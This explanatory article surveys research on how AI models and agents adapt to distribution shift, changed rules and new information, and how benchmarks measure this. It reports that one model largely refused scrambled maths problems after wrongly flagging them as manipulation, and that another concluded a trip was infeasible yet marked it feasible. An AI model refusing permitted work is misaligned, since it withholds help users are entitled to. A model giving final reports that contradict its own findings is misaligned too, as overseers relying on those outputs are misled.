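# Can AI systems adapt quickly to new and changing situations?

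## What does it mean to adapt quickly to a new situation?

In artificial intelligence research, adaptation is a system's ability to change how it goes about a task when circumstances differ from those it was prepared for. This is different from being good at the task. Suppose a language model working at a computer's command line has to add up the figures in a folder of sales files and save the total in a directory called /workspace. It reads the files, writes a short program, runs it and saves the result. The next day it gets the same job with the same files, but an administrator has made /workspace read-only, so programs can read what is there but can't add to it. The model writes the same program, gets an error when saving, runs the program again, gets the same error and stops. The arithmetic is no harder, but the model's approach relied on the directory accepting a new file, an assumption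 that wasn't in the instructions and was no longer true.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "environmental novelty" for a change that leaves the goal the same but breaks an assumption behind a strategy that used to work. A read-only directory is one example. Adapting, in this sense, means revising the strategy and still completing the original task in any way its terms allow.

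### Models, agents and harnesses

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their abilities from training. A training program runs the model over enormous amounts of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) more accurately. Later rounds of training reward helpful answers and completed tasks. The developer then usually freezes the weights and puts the model into service. A model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. If the cutoff falls in January and a user asks who won an election in June, the weights contain no record of the result.

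An agent is a model that acts over many steps by using tools and reading the results. The model itself only takes in text or images and produces output. The software around it, called a harness, gives it observations, carries out its actions and controls what earlier information stays available to it. An agent's success therefore depends on both the model and the harness. For example, a model that could have worked out why a save failed may never do so if the harness deletes old error messages to free up space.

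A model can change its behaviour while its weights stay frozen. In-context learning is a change in behaviour caused by the model's input, as when an error message leads the model to try a different command. A harness can also save notes from past attempts and add them to the input later. The remaining way to adapt is to keep updating the weights after the model is deployed. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) groups saved notes with the input because they also leave the weights frozen, and it repeats an analogy that compares the input to short-term memory and updated weights to long-term memory.

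### Changed inputs and changed rules

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a model's training data and the cases it is used on. Cases that differ systematically from the training data are called out-of-distribution. Moving a camera to another street probably causes a shift, but one odd photograph does not.

If *x* is an input and *y* is the correct answer, the probability of each pair is P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y* | *x*) × P(*x*), and either factor can change. P(*x*) describes which inputs occur and how often. P(*y* | *x*) is the rule, possibly probabilistic, that links an input to its correct answer.

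Statisticians use the term covariate shift when the inputs change but the rule for classifying them doesn't. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. What counts as a pedestrian hasn't changed, but the brightness and contrast are unlike anything in the training set. In concept shift, or concept drift, the rule changes while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a program sorts post into letters and parcels using a 500-gram limit, and the post office lowers the limit to 250 grams. The same mix of envelopes arrives, but the program now puts every 300-gram envelope in the wrong pile.

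(There is also label shift, where the mix of correct answers changes while each class looks as it did. In an influenza season more of a clinic's patients have influenza, with the usual symptoms.)

According to *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a changed rule is perhaps the hardest of these to adapt to, because it alters the link from *x* to *y*, which is exactly what a model trained on labelled examples tries to estimate. A changed rule is also hard to detect. A monitor that watches only the inputs can raise an alarm at the first night-time image, but a 300-gram envelope looks the same as before, so the new limit goes unnoticed until feedback arrives, such as a complaint. Rules can also change without anyone deciding or announcing it. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) observes that concept shift can occur wherever people define a category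 relative to some frame of reference. For example, inflation changes which flats count as expensive.

The read-only directory resembles a rule change. The same command, issued in what looks like the same place, has a different result.

### Four situations

What an agent has to do depends on how its surroundings behave, and it helps to keep four cases apart.

A situation can be **new but fixed**, meaning that the agent has never encountered the environment, but the rules stay the same while it learns them. The puzzle games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) are an example. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and nothing changes until the player acts. The agent mainly has to explore, which means choosing some actions to learn from them rather than to make progress. It then has to use its observations to work out how the environment works, and plan accordingly. Habits from other environments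 may mislead it, but whatever it correctly learns about this one stays true.

In a **familiar situation that has changed once**, the agent has a method that used to work, so it has no particular reason to explore. Often this is a silent change, which the agent must discover without being told. Singh and colleagues break the response into stages, and the directory example shows why they are separate. First, evidence of the change has to appear, such as a message refusing permission. The agent then has to recognise that the message is unexpected and not a passing glitch. Next, it has to diagnose whether the disk is full, the path is wrong, or the directory is read-only. Only a correct diagnosis points reliably to a revised method, which might be to restore write access and carry on, provided the agent has the authority to do so. If the administrator locked the directory on purpose, the agent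 should ask instead.

A change rarely invalidates all of an agent's stored knowledge. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) describes a test in which unannounced changes invalidate only part of what an agent has saved. An agent that keeps all its notes will continue to make mistakes based on the outdated ones, but wiping them all forces it to relearn things that were still correct. Rules can also change during an interaction, as in *AdaExploreBench* (2026), where the agent must detect the unannounced shift and explore again.

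**Continually changing.** An environment is non-stationary if its underlying rules or probabilities change over time. A single change meets this definition, but continual change, as in fuel prices or the demand for hospital beds, is harder to handle. The agent never finishes learning and must keep deciding how quickly to discard old information. Suppose an agent estimates daily demand by averaging the last 30 days. If demand is rising steadily, the average reflects the level of about two weeks ago. Averaging only the last three days cuts the delay to one day, but then a single unusual day can badly distort the estimate. The best window depends on how fast the environment is changing and how noisy the observations are, and both of those can change too.

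Some environments change because of what the agent does or predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gave the name "performative" to predictions that influence the outcome they aim to predict, and offers traffic, credit and share prices as examples. A bank that rates a borrower as risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. An app that reports a clear road sends drivers onto it, and the road fills up. The credit forecast is self-fulfilling and the traffic forecast is self-negating, in the terms of a later review also titled *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023).

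The usual remedy is to retrain on newer data. But *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes how this creates a loop in which the developer fits a model, its deployment shifts the distribution, and the developer has to fit it again. One possible goal is an equilibrium, where the model is optimal for the conditions it creates. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also distinguish between learning, where a forecaster improves its record by modelling people better, and steering, where it does so by pushing them towards behaviour that fits its forecasts. It is impossible to tell which happened from the record alone. An agent in such an environment has to consider whether it caused each unexpected result itself.

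### Skill, and the speed of acquiring it

Being able to do a task is different from being able to learn it. In people, skill is fair evidence of an ability to learn, since a strong chess player must have learned the game. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that this inference fails for machines. Developers can reach almost any level of skill at a given task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice data, and the resulting system may be useless at even slightly different tasks. Chollet therefore treats skill as the output of intelligence, and proposes defining intelligence itself as skill-acquisition efficiency, or "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", provided that the tasks are valuable and involve uncertainty.

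The formal version scores each task roughly as

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and then averages over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks that matter more. Chollet expresses the last three quantities relative to the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Priors are the part of that program which the system's starting state already supplies. Experience is the relevant and new information that arrives during practice; if a slow learner has to see a lesson again before absorbing it, the repetition counts again. Generalisation difficulty is the part still missing even when one has both the starting state and the shortest program that handles all the practice cases perfectly.

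Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4, and both start with priors of 0.2. One needs 0.4 of experience, and the other needs 0.8 because it must be given everything twice. A test of final skill would score them equally. But if we leave skill aside and divide difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, the first system's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67, and the second's is 0.4 ÷ 1.0, or 0.4.

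Chollet describes three degrees of generalisation, which differ in how far a system can go beyond the cases it learned from. An image classifier shows local generalisation, or robustness, when it handles new photographs of cats and dogs like those it learned from. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, means handling situations that the developers could not have foreseen within one wide area of activity, such as a robot that can enter any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

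Chollet's formula can guide the design of tests but cannot itself produce scores, because no procedure can find the length of the shortest program in general. Tests therefore have to stand in for it, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. Chollet does not present it as the only correct definition. The formalism also starts the learner afresh on each task, a simplification he acknowledges, and its measure of priors counts only information relevant to the solution. It has no separate term for knowledge that used to be right and is now wrong. Such knowledge counts against the system only indirectly, through extra experience or lower skill. The definition therefore fits a new but fixed environment better than one that changes after the agent has learned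 it.

### What to count

A fixed benchmark is a test whose tasks, rules and scoring stay the same between runs. The most common score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a system solves on a single attempt. Singh and colleagues measure the effect of a change with the adaptation gap, which is the pass@1 score before the change minus the score after it, on tasks with the same goal. An agent that falls from 80% to 50% has a gap of 30 percentage points. An agent that fails every task before and after the change has a gap of zero, so the gap means little without both scores.

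The gap also does not directly measure speed. That requires something like recovery time, which is the number of actions, tasks or days after a change before performance returns to a stated level. The most useful unit depends on the situation. For an agent that answers customers after a refund policy has changed, it may be the number of customers who get a wrong answer before the agent corrects itself. An operator might care more about tokens or money, and anyone relying on a forecast during a crisis will count hours.

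In a game, the obvious way to measure how quickly a player adapts is to count its actions. Action efficiency is how few actions a player needs to solve an environment, compared with people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) divides those actions into exploration, to find out the rules, and execution, to apply a strategy. It compares only first runs, because a second run would partly measure memory. This measure favours players that learn a lot from each observation over those that rely on blind trial and error.

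Counting actions also leaves things out. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that data, time, computing power and risk are all resources, and calls the choice to combine them into one number "opinionated". Reasoning steps, tool calls and internal retries do not count as actions. One agent might solve a level in 12 moves after 40 minutes of expensive computation, while another takes 60 moves but finishes in two minutes for a few cents. The first is faster by action count, even though it used more time and money. Its delay is harmless in a turn-based puzzle, because the game waits, but in a market or a military crisis the situation may have changed by the time it has an answer. If each move is expensive or impossible to undo, though, taking only 12 moves may be worth the long computation.

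## What does a fixed benchmark score say about unfamiliar cases?

Most published scores for AI models are pass@1 on a fixed benchmark. Such a score estimates the average success rate on cases chosen in the same way as the benchmark's. One such benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard test of programming ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, each based on an issue reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. A model that solves 400 of them scores 80%, with the usual 95% margin of error being about 3.5 points either way. That margin applies to other issues chosen in the same way from the same projects. It doesn't apply to a company's private code in another language, and adding more problems from the same 12 projects wouldn't make it apply.

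Even the estimate for similar cases can be wrong. If test items or their answers were in the model's training data, which is called contamination, the score partly measures memory. A developer can also tune a model to a test's format without using any test items, for instance by training it on thousands of problems with the same layout. The model then gets better at problems in that layout, but perhaps not at the same problems in a different one. And because the rules of a fixed benchmark never change, a model loses no points for being unable to change its method. The program that sorts post by a 500-gram limit would get full marks on any test written before the post office lowered the limit.

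### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

On SWE-bench Verified, a model receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix. The model proposes a change, and hidden tests check whether the issue is fixed and everything else still works. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures were due to the models themselves.

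At least six software engineers independently reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the 138, was a test that required the solution to be written in one particular way. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

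OpenAI also found contamination. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve. One task needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model gave from memory the approximate version of the software that introduced the parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the task for at least some problems.

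The flawed tests lower the score by rejecting good work, while contamination raises it by rewarding memory. A model that remembers the answer can also pass a flawed test that nobody could pass from the description alone. About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are flawed. If none of them could be solved fairly, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84%, so the best score of 80.9% was already near the limit and further gains might well come from memory. However, OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added, and a model that can recite a repair might have solved the problem without remembering it. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken too.

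### Old problems with new numbers

Outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data, but they can alter a well-known problem, for example by changing its numbers, and see whether the score falls. It should fall if the model memorised the answer instead of learning the method.

The best-known study of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, and wrote 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models, reported a consistent drop in scores, and suggested that the models had limited ability to reason logically. Many people have cited this result as evidence that language models only match patterns.

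Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez repeated the test on 20 of the same models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) and found a statistically significant change in only 8. One reason is that the 50 variants of a question aren't independent evidence. A model that struggles with one question about discounts will probably get many of its variants wrong too, so the analysis has to account for how difficult each question is. They also found that the new numbers tended to be larger than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder even when the reasoning is good. After they accounted for this, the drop was no longer significant in half of the 8 models. When the models wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, the size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect. Reliance on learned patterns seemed to be the sole explanation in only two models.

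The other 12 models may still have had a small drop, since a comparison based on 100 original questions can easily miss one. All 20 models are also fairly old, with fewer than 30 billion weights each, so neither study provides much evidence about current systems.

Later tests with changed numbers have given conflicting results. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a 2025 review, describes a test called RoR-Bench in which changing the numbers clearly lowered the scores of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. But *GeoLaux* (2025) changed the numbers in 159 geometry problems, had people check every new version, and found no significant change in scores. The models almost never gave the old answers. These problems come from a new collection, so the models may have had little to memorise. The result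 is therefore better evidence that the models had not memorised this test's answers than that they would do equally well on altered versions of famous problems.

*ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewrote maths problems so that the original answer is given and one of the original numbers has to be found. Suppose a shop sells 12 melons at £3 each, and the original problem is to find the total, £36. The reversed problem is to find how many melons the shop sold if it took £36 at £3 each. A model that replies "36" to the reversed problem is probably repeating a memorised answer.

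Zhao and colleagues tried this on 20 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and six collections of problems, sampling ten answers to each problem. On GSM8K, 15 of the 20 models did worse on the reversed versions. Mixtral-8x7B fell from 57.4% to 42.9%, but Qwen2.5-32B fell only from 96.4% to 95.6%. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American competition for strong school students, 14 of the 20 did better on the reversed versions. Reversing a problem can evidently make it easier or harder, and AIME has few problems, so a change in score isn't a reliable measure of memorisation.

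On one collection, several models had about the same average score before and after but solved a different set of problems. Related models tended to fail on the same reversed problems. Zhao and colleagues argue that difficulty alone would not produce this pattern, and suggest shared training data as one possible cause.

### The same problem in disguise

Changing how a problem is presented, but not the problem itself, avoids some of these difficulties and shows more directly whether a model depends on a familiar format. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of AIME problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or writing the text up and down the columns of a grid. They told the model in plain English how to undo the scrambling, so it only had to decode the problem and solve it.

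Averaged over the 13 versions, accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B, two open-weight models that scored well on the ordinary versions. Golikov and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of such models is overfitted to standard formatting, meaning too specialised for it. Another part of the explanation is that models read text in tokens, or fragments of words, which makes it hard to reassemble a sentence from single letters. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate it. A single accuracy figure would not have distinguished this refusal from failures of reasoning.

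Rewording a familiar task can also change too little to test much. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reworded the rules of noughts and crosses and of Nim, a game of taking objects from piles, while keeping the positions and moves the same. Each model played 100 games per version, and the quality of play hardly changed. The models' written reasoning showed that they often recognised the game from the new rules. Recognising a familiar game from an unfamiliar description is a useful kind of generalisation, but the model can then use whatever it remembers about that game.

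Planning problems are a stronger test, and they provide some of the best evidence that current models can generalise robustly. A few years ago, several studies concluded that language models couldn't plan. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems across eight kinds of task, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. The models received a formal description of the starting position, the goal and every possible action, and a separate program checked each plan. The researchers then replaced all the meaningful names with random strings, so an instruction to drive a truck from one city to another became four random strings.

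| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

Disguising the names makes no difference to the conventional program, because it doesn't use their meanings. All the language models solved fewer problems with disguised names, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer and still nearly matched the specialised software, though it used far more computing.

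In its reasoning, the model regularly recognised four of the eight kinds of task, including the block-stacking one, despite the random names. On the four kinds that it never recognised, it solved 134 problems with the random names, down from 141, the same net loss of seven as on the four that it did recognise. Memory of the particular task therefore can't explain most of that result. The model may still have relied on general planning methods from its training, but applying a known method to a problem it doesn't recognise can reasonably be called generalisation.

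The software around a model can also affect how well it handles unfamiliar problems. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash by itself solved about 97% of four sets of planning problems, two of which were disguised. GPT-5.4 did much worse by itself, but with added planning software it solved every problem in three of the sets and over 90% in the fourth.

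### Rare material under known rules

Models do worse when the material is rare, even if the rules are public and unchanged. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, gave five leading models 80 programming problems to solve in five esoteric languages, which people mostly invent as jokes or puzzles. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript, but scores in the esoteric languages were between 0% and 11%. All five languages can in principle express the same solutions.

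The striking drop could come from the languages being unfamiliar, from their being awkward to use, or from both. One of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, each a single character, so even multiplying two numbers takes a fiddly series of loops. An experienced programmer who had just learned it would also make far more mistakes in it than in Python. The result shows that a perfect score in Python is a poor guide to performance in these languages, but not how much each cause contributes to the drop.

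Chess allows a somewhat cleaner comparison because the pieces move by the same rules in every position. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were familiar, each having occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The researchers made another third by playing ten random moves for each side, and the rest by placing pieces on the board at random, subject to a few validity rules.

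Gemini 3 Flash proposed an illegal move 0.2% of the time in familiar positions, 8.2% after random moves and 51.6% on the scattered boards. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Pleiss and colleagues consider this their most robust evidence of a failure to generalise, because a player who has learned how a bishop moves should move it legally in any position.

The evidence is good, but it has limits. Both models ran at their lowest reasoning settings. About 14% of Claude's answers were not in valid chess notation and counted as illegal moves, so its figures partly measure formatting. The test also had no human comparison, and some of the strange positions may simply be harder to play.

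More reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss per move by 72%. Pleiss and colleagues measure loss in hundredths of a pawn and count an illegal move as 1,000. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost about 12 per move in familiar positions but 299, roughly the value of a bishop or knight, on scattered boards. It also used about five times as many tokens on the scattered boards.

A strong current model's high benchmark score predicts quite well how it will handle a known kind of problem with new numbers or names. The score is a much less reliable predictor for material that rarely appears in training data, and that material is often harder as well.

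### Harder data or an outdated model?

The same ambiguity affects tests that use data from after a model's training period. *Wild-Time* (2022) brought together seven datasets ordered by date, so researchers could train a model on earlier data and test it on later data. Researchers usually measured the gap between accuracy on data from the training period and accuracy on later data, and many took a large gap as a sign that the model had failed to adapt.

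In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle object that this gap mixes two causes. The model may be out of date, or the later data may be harder for any model, even one trained on them. They separate the two by training another model on the later data and using its accuracy as a realistic maximum.

Suppose a spam filter trained on emails from 2020 classifies 90% of that year's emails correctly, but only 72% of the emails from 2024. The gap is 18 points. What it means depends on how well a filter trained on 2024 emails does:

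| | If the later emails are harder | If the old filter is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter on 2020 emails | 90% | 90% |
| Old filter on 2024 emails | 72% | 72% |
| Retrained filter on 2024 emails | 75% | 90% |
| Old filter's share of the retrained score | 96% | 80% |

In the left-hand column, even the retrained filter scores only 75%, so 15 of the 18 points were lost because the emails got harder and only 3 because the old filter was out of date. Perhaps spammers have learned to write like ordinary people. In the right-hand column, the emails are no harder than before, and retraining would recover all 18 points.

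Iovine and colleagues applied the idea to classifying students as male or female in American school portraits from 1930 to 2013. Around 1970, one model's accuracy fell from 99% on photographs from its training period to 77% on later ones. But it still achieved about 90% of the accuracy of models retrained on the later photographs. Iovine and colleagues conclude that the drop is largely because the later photographs are harder to classify. Their figures imply that the retrained models averaged about 86%, so roughly 13 of the 22 points lost come from harder photographs and a still substantial 9 from the model being out of date.

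On satellite images, by contrast, one method was only 63% as accurate as retrained models and another was 80% as accurate, even though the first had been slightly more accurate on data from its training period. Accuracy on familiar data was therefore a poor guide to which method would stay accurate later.

Comparison with a retrained model can mislead if there are few examples from the later period, because the retrained model may do badly for lack of data and make the later data look harder than it is. Iovine and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Retraining a large language model for every period would be extremely expensive. Comparing the model with its successor is not an adequate substitute, because the two usually differ in size and training method as well as in the age of their data.

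### New questions under the same rules

Test-makers can address contamination by continually replacing the questions, either with ones written after a model's knowledge cutoff or with ones a program generates for each test. Corrêa and colleagues, for example, generated 360 planning problems. Rossiello and Subramaniam (2026) argue for generating questions at the moment of evaluation. A model can't have memorised a question that didn't exist when its training ended, whereas any fixed set on the internet may eventually end up in training data.

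The difficulty of new questions can easily drift, as the larger numbers in *GSM-Symbolic* show. If scores fall from one edition to the next, the evaluator has to find out whether the new questions are harder, just as with the spam filter. Generating new questions also only keeps a model from relying on its memory of individual questions. A model that has never seen a particular block-stacking puzzle may still have seen thousands of others and know that unstacking everything onto the table first is a safe strategy.

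More importantly for adaptation, new questions usually keep the same rule for what counts as a correct answer. In terms of distribution shift, P(*x*) may change but P(*y* | *x*) doesn't. A pocket calculator could solve a million new addition problems every day without adapting. Even questions about recent events mostly test whether the model has newer information or can look it up. The usual format also treats each question separately, so the model has no chance to see the consequences of a mistake and do better on the next question.

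To test adaptation, the evaluator has to change something the agent was relying on, for example by cutting a shop's refund period from 30 days to 14 halfway through the test. Testing the agent on a thousand new customers under the old policy would show only that it can apply the 30-day rule. Another agent that scores lower under that rule may do better after the change.

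## By what means can a model adapt after training?

Suppose the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14 one morning, and a customer writes in that afternoon. The agent's weights come from training that ended months ago, so anything they encode about the shop reflects the 30-day rule. The new rule can still reach the agent's answer in five ways. Someone can put the rule in the model's input, the agent can look it up, the harness can supply it from notes on an earlier conversation, the shop can train the model further on its own cases, or the shop can wait for the developer to release a new version.

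| Route | What triggers it | When it takes effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | New text in the input | From the next token | While the text stays in the input |
| Searching | The agent or harness runs a search | Seconds or minutes later | While the results stay in the input |
| Saved notes | The agent or harness stores something from a task | From the next task | Until someone deletes or replaces the note |
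| Updating the weights during use | New feedback, or an alarm that something has changed | After some training, often minutes or longer | Until later training overwrites it |
| Retraining by the developer | The developer's decision | Usually weeks or months later | Until a later version changes it |

### In-context learning

A language model calculates each new token from its weights and the text in its input. If someone adds a sentence about the 14-day rule to the input, the model uses it to calculate the next token. This is called in-context learning, and it is the fastest way for a model to adapt after training. Search and saved notes depend on it because they work by adding text to the input.

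The effect lasts only as long as the text remains in the model's input. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, so during a long task the harness has to drop or summarise older material, and the 14-day rule may be lost.

A model can also use a new fact in its reasoning but fail to apply it to its final decision. In an example from *LiveGeo* (2026), a test of agents that plan journeys, Claude Opus 5 had to decide whether someone could complete a trip, including a 20-minute meeting, in 56 minutes. It first estimated 50 minutes. It then found a traffic alert that added 12 minutes, recalculated the total as 62, and explained that the trip would not fit. But it still marked the trip as feasible in the final decision field. A program that read only that field would have approved a trip that was six minutes too long. This is a single case, so it doesn't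 show how often such errors happen.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, measured how quickly agents respond to a new instruction. They gave six models 165 tasks on websites, each starting with an incomplete or mistaken request, and sent a message completing or correcting it about 60% of the way through. Success rose for roughly ten actions after the message and then levelled off. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within ten actions and 55% within thirty. The other five models reached between 23% and 44% within thirty. The agents took about as many actions as before but usually produced more text. The comparison runs never received the message, so these figures don't separate failures caused by the interruption from those caused by the difficulty of the tasks.

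### When facts change during the reasoning

Reasoning models can write thousands of words before they answer, and a fact may change in that time. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle such changes by altering known problems and then correcting them partway through the model's reasoning. One altered problem asks for the smallest possible perimeter of a triangle with two sides of length 10 and a third side of prime length. The answer is 22. The update changes the equal sides to 8, allows any whole number for the third, and asks for the largest perimeter. The answer is then 31, but a model that ignores the update will answer 22.

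The researchers first let each model finish reasoning. They then cut that reasoning off at points between 10% and 90% of its length, inserted the update and let the model continue. The main tests used three open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2) on three sets of maths problems and one of programming problems. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late.

Because the corrected problems are public, a model could have remembered the original answers. Wu and colleagues checked this by giving the models the altered problems without the update. The models almost never produced the original answers.

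Many of the errors followed a pattern the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model notices the update, questions whether it is right, and carries on with the old problem. At the 30% mark, Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the errors after an update to this pattern, though GPT-OSS showed little of it. They had told the models at the start to expect updates. They then tried adding a short passage after the update, written as if by the model, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This eliminated the problem on the two easier maths sets and reduced it on competition maths and programming.

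The models were evidently able to solve the easier problems, but they failed because they didn't trust the new information. Some doubt is reasonable, because users' messages don't normally appear in the middle of a model's reasoning, and an attacker could insert a false "verified" update just as easily. Every update in this study was genuine and useful, so models did better by trusting them, and the study didn't test whether they would reject false ones.

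The models usually needed less reasoning to incorporate an update than to start again. On programming problems, GPT-OSS never used more than 110% of its original amount of reasoning, and its accuracy was about the same whenever the update came. A late change therefore needn't require much extra reasoning if the model accepts it.

The 2026 version of the study adds newer and larger models. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, also showed self-doubt, though the added passage affected it less. Most companies that sell access to their models don't let outsiders edit the reasoning, so Wu and colleagues could only test GPT-5.4 Mini by switching off its internal reasoning and having it write out its thinking in its answer. It also showed self-doubt, but they warn that the model performs far below its normal ability in this setup. The study therefore provides little evidence about the strongest current models.

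*EchoChain* (2026) interrupted voice models in the middle of an answer, and no model passed more than half of the 200 conversations. The models did better when they did not have to listen and speak at the same time, which suggests that the interruptions caused a substantial share of the failures. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) offers a partial remedy that needs no training. It inserts new information into the model's record of the question, its reasoning and its answer all at once. When the information arrived early, models did nearly as well as when they had all of it from the start, but accuracy again fell the later it arrived.

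Wu and colleagues found that asking a model to answer faster on hard problems sometimes made it stop reasoning almost immediately and give a wrong answer. They call this panic, and it lowered accuracy by up to 30%. It was more common in GPT-OSS-120B than in the smaller version (53% versus 31%).

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out that reasoning models are usually trained in environments that stand still until the model acts. This doesn't prepare them for time pressure. In a real-time environment, an action takes effect in whatever situation exists when the model produces it. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, had agents play three games, including Snake, that keep running while the agent thinks. As the games got harder and the time shorter, an agent that combined quick reactions with slower planning did better than one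 that used either alone.

### Searching for fresh information

An agent with a search tool can use facts from after its knowledge cutoff, for example by reading the current refund policy on a shop's website, but it has to realise that it should look. A customer's question about whether the policy has changed is a strong hint to look, but if the customer only asks for help returning a coat bought three weeks ago, the agent may apply the rule it remembers.

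*BlindToChange* (2026) compares direct questions of this kind with indirect ones, using recent events such as a death or a new person taking over a job. Agents gave outdated advice in response to indirect questions for several reasons. Some never searched, or searched only for other parts of the request. Others searched for the right thing, but the results described what the person was doing before the event, which made the old fact look current. In other cases the agent had evidence of the change in its input and still gave the outdated recommendation, much as in the journey example.

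More reasoning helped mainly by getting models to search at all. No other kind of failure changed by more than five percentage points in any model, so more reasoning seems to do little for an agent that has searched and found only old pages.

### Notes and memory between tasks

If a customer complains on Monday about a wrong answer, the agent can use a saved note about the 14-day rule to answer correctly on Tuesday without searching. The harness may save a full transcript, a summary, or a general lesson. For the next task, it selects some of this material, such as the newest entries or the ones most similar to the new request.

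A note helps only if it is in the input, so the context window still limits how many notes a model can use. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* measured how quickly transcripts fill it. For one software project, about 76,000 tokens were available for past attempts. By the last task, an agent that dropped the oldest transcripts first could fit material from only about six of the 21 earlier tasks.

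Notes can also go out of date, as Monday's will if the shop returns to 30 days in December. *EvoArena* (2026) tests for this by turning existing benchmarks into chains of versions, so an agent must work out from its results which of its knowledge still holds. A later section covers how well agents maintain such notes.

### Updating the weights during use

Training can also continue after deployment, using the results of the agent's own tasks. What the model learns this way takes up no space in the input, but the training requires usable feedback, computing power, and often many attempts.

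Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, built a robot controller that starts its own training when something changes. It includes a world model, a network trained to predict what the robot will observe and how much reward it will receive. Reward is a number that measures success, such as how fast a car drives without hitting anything. The controller works as follows:

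1. While the robot operates, the world model predicts the next 15 steps, and the controller compares the predictions with what happens.
2. If the error in either the observations or the reward moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the controller treats this as a change.
3. It then retrains the world model on new data only, because data from before the change may be misleading.
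4. It uses the world model to simulate experience and improves its driving or walking mostly on that.
5. It stops when the reward, the prediction errors and several internal measures have settled.

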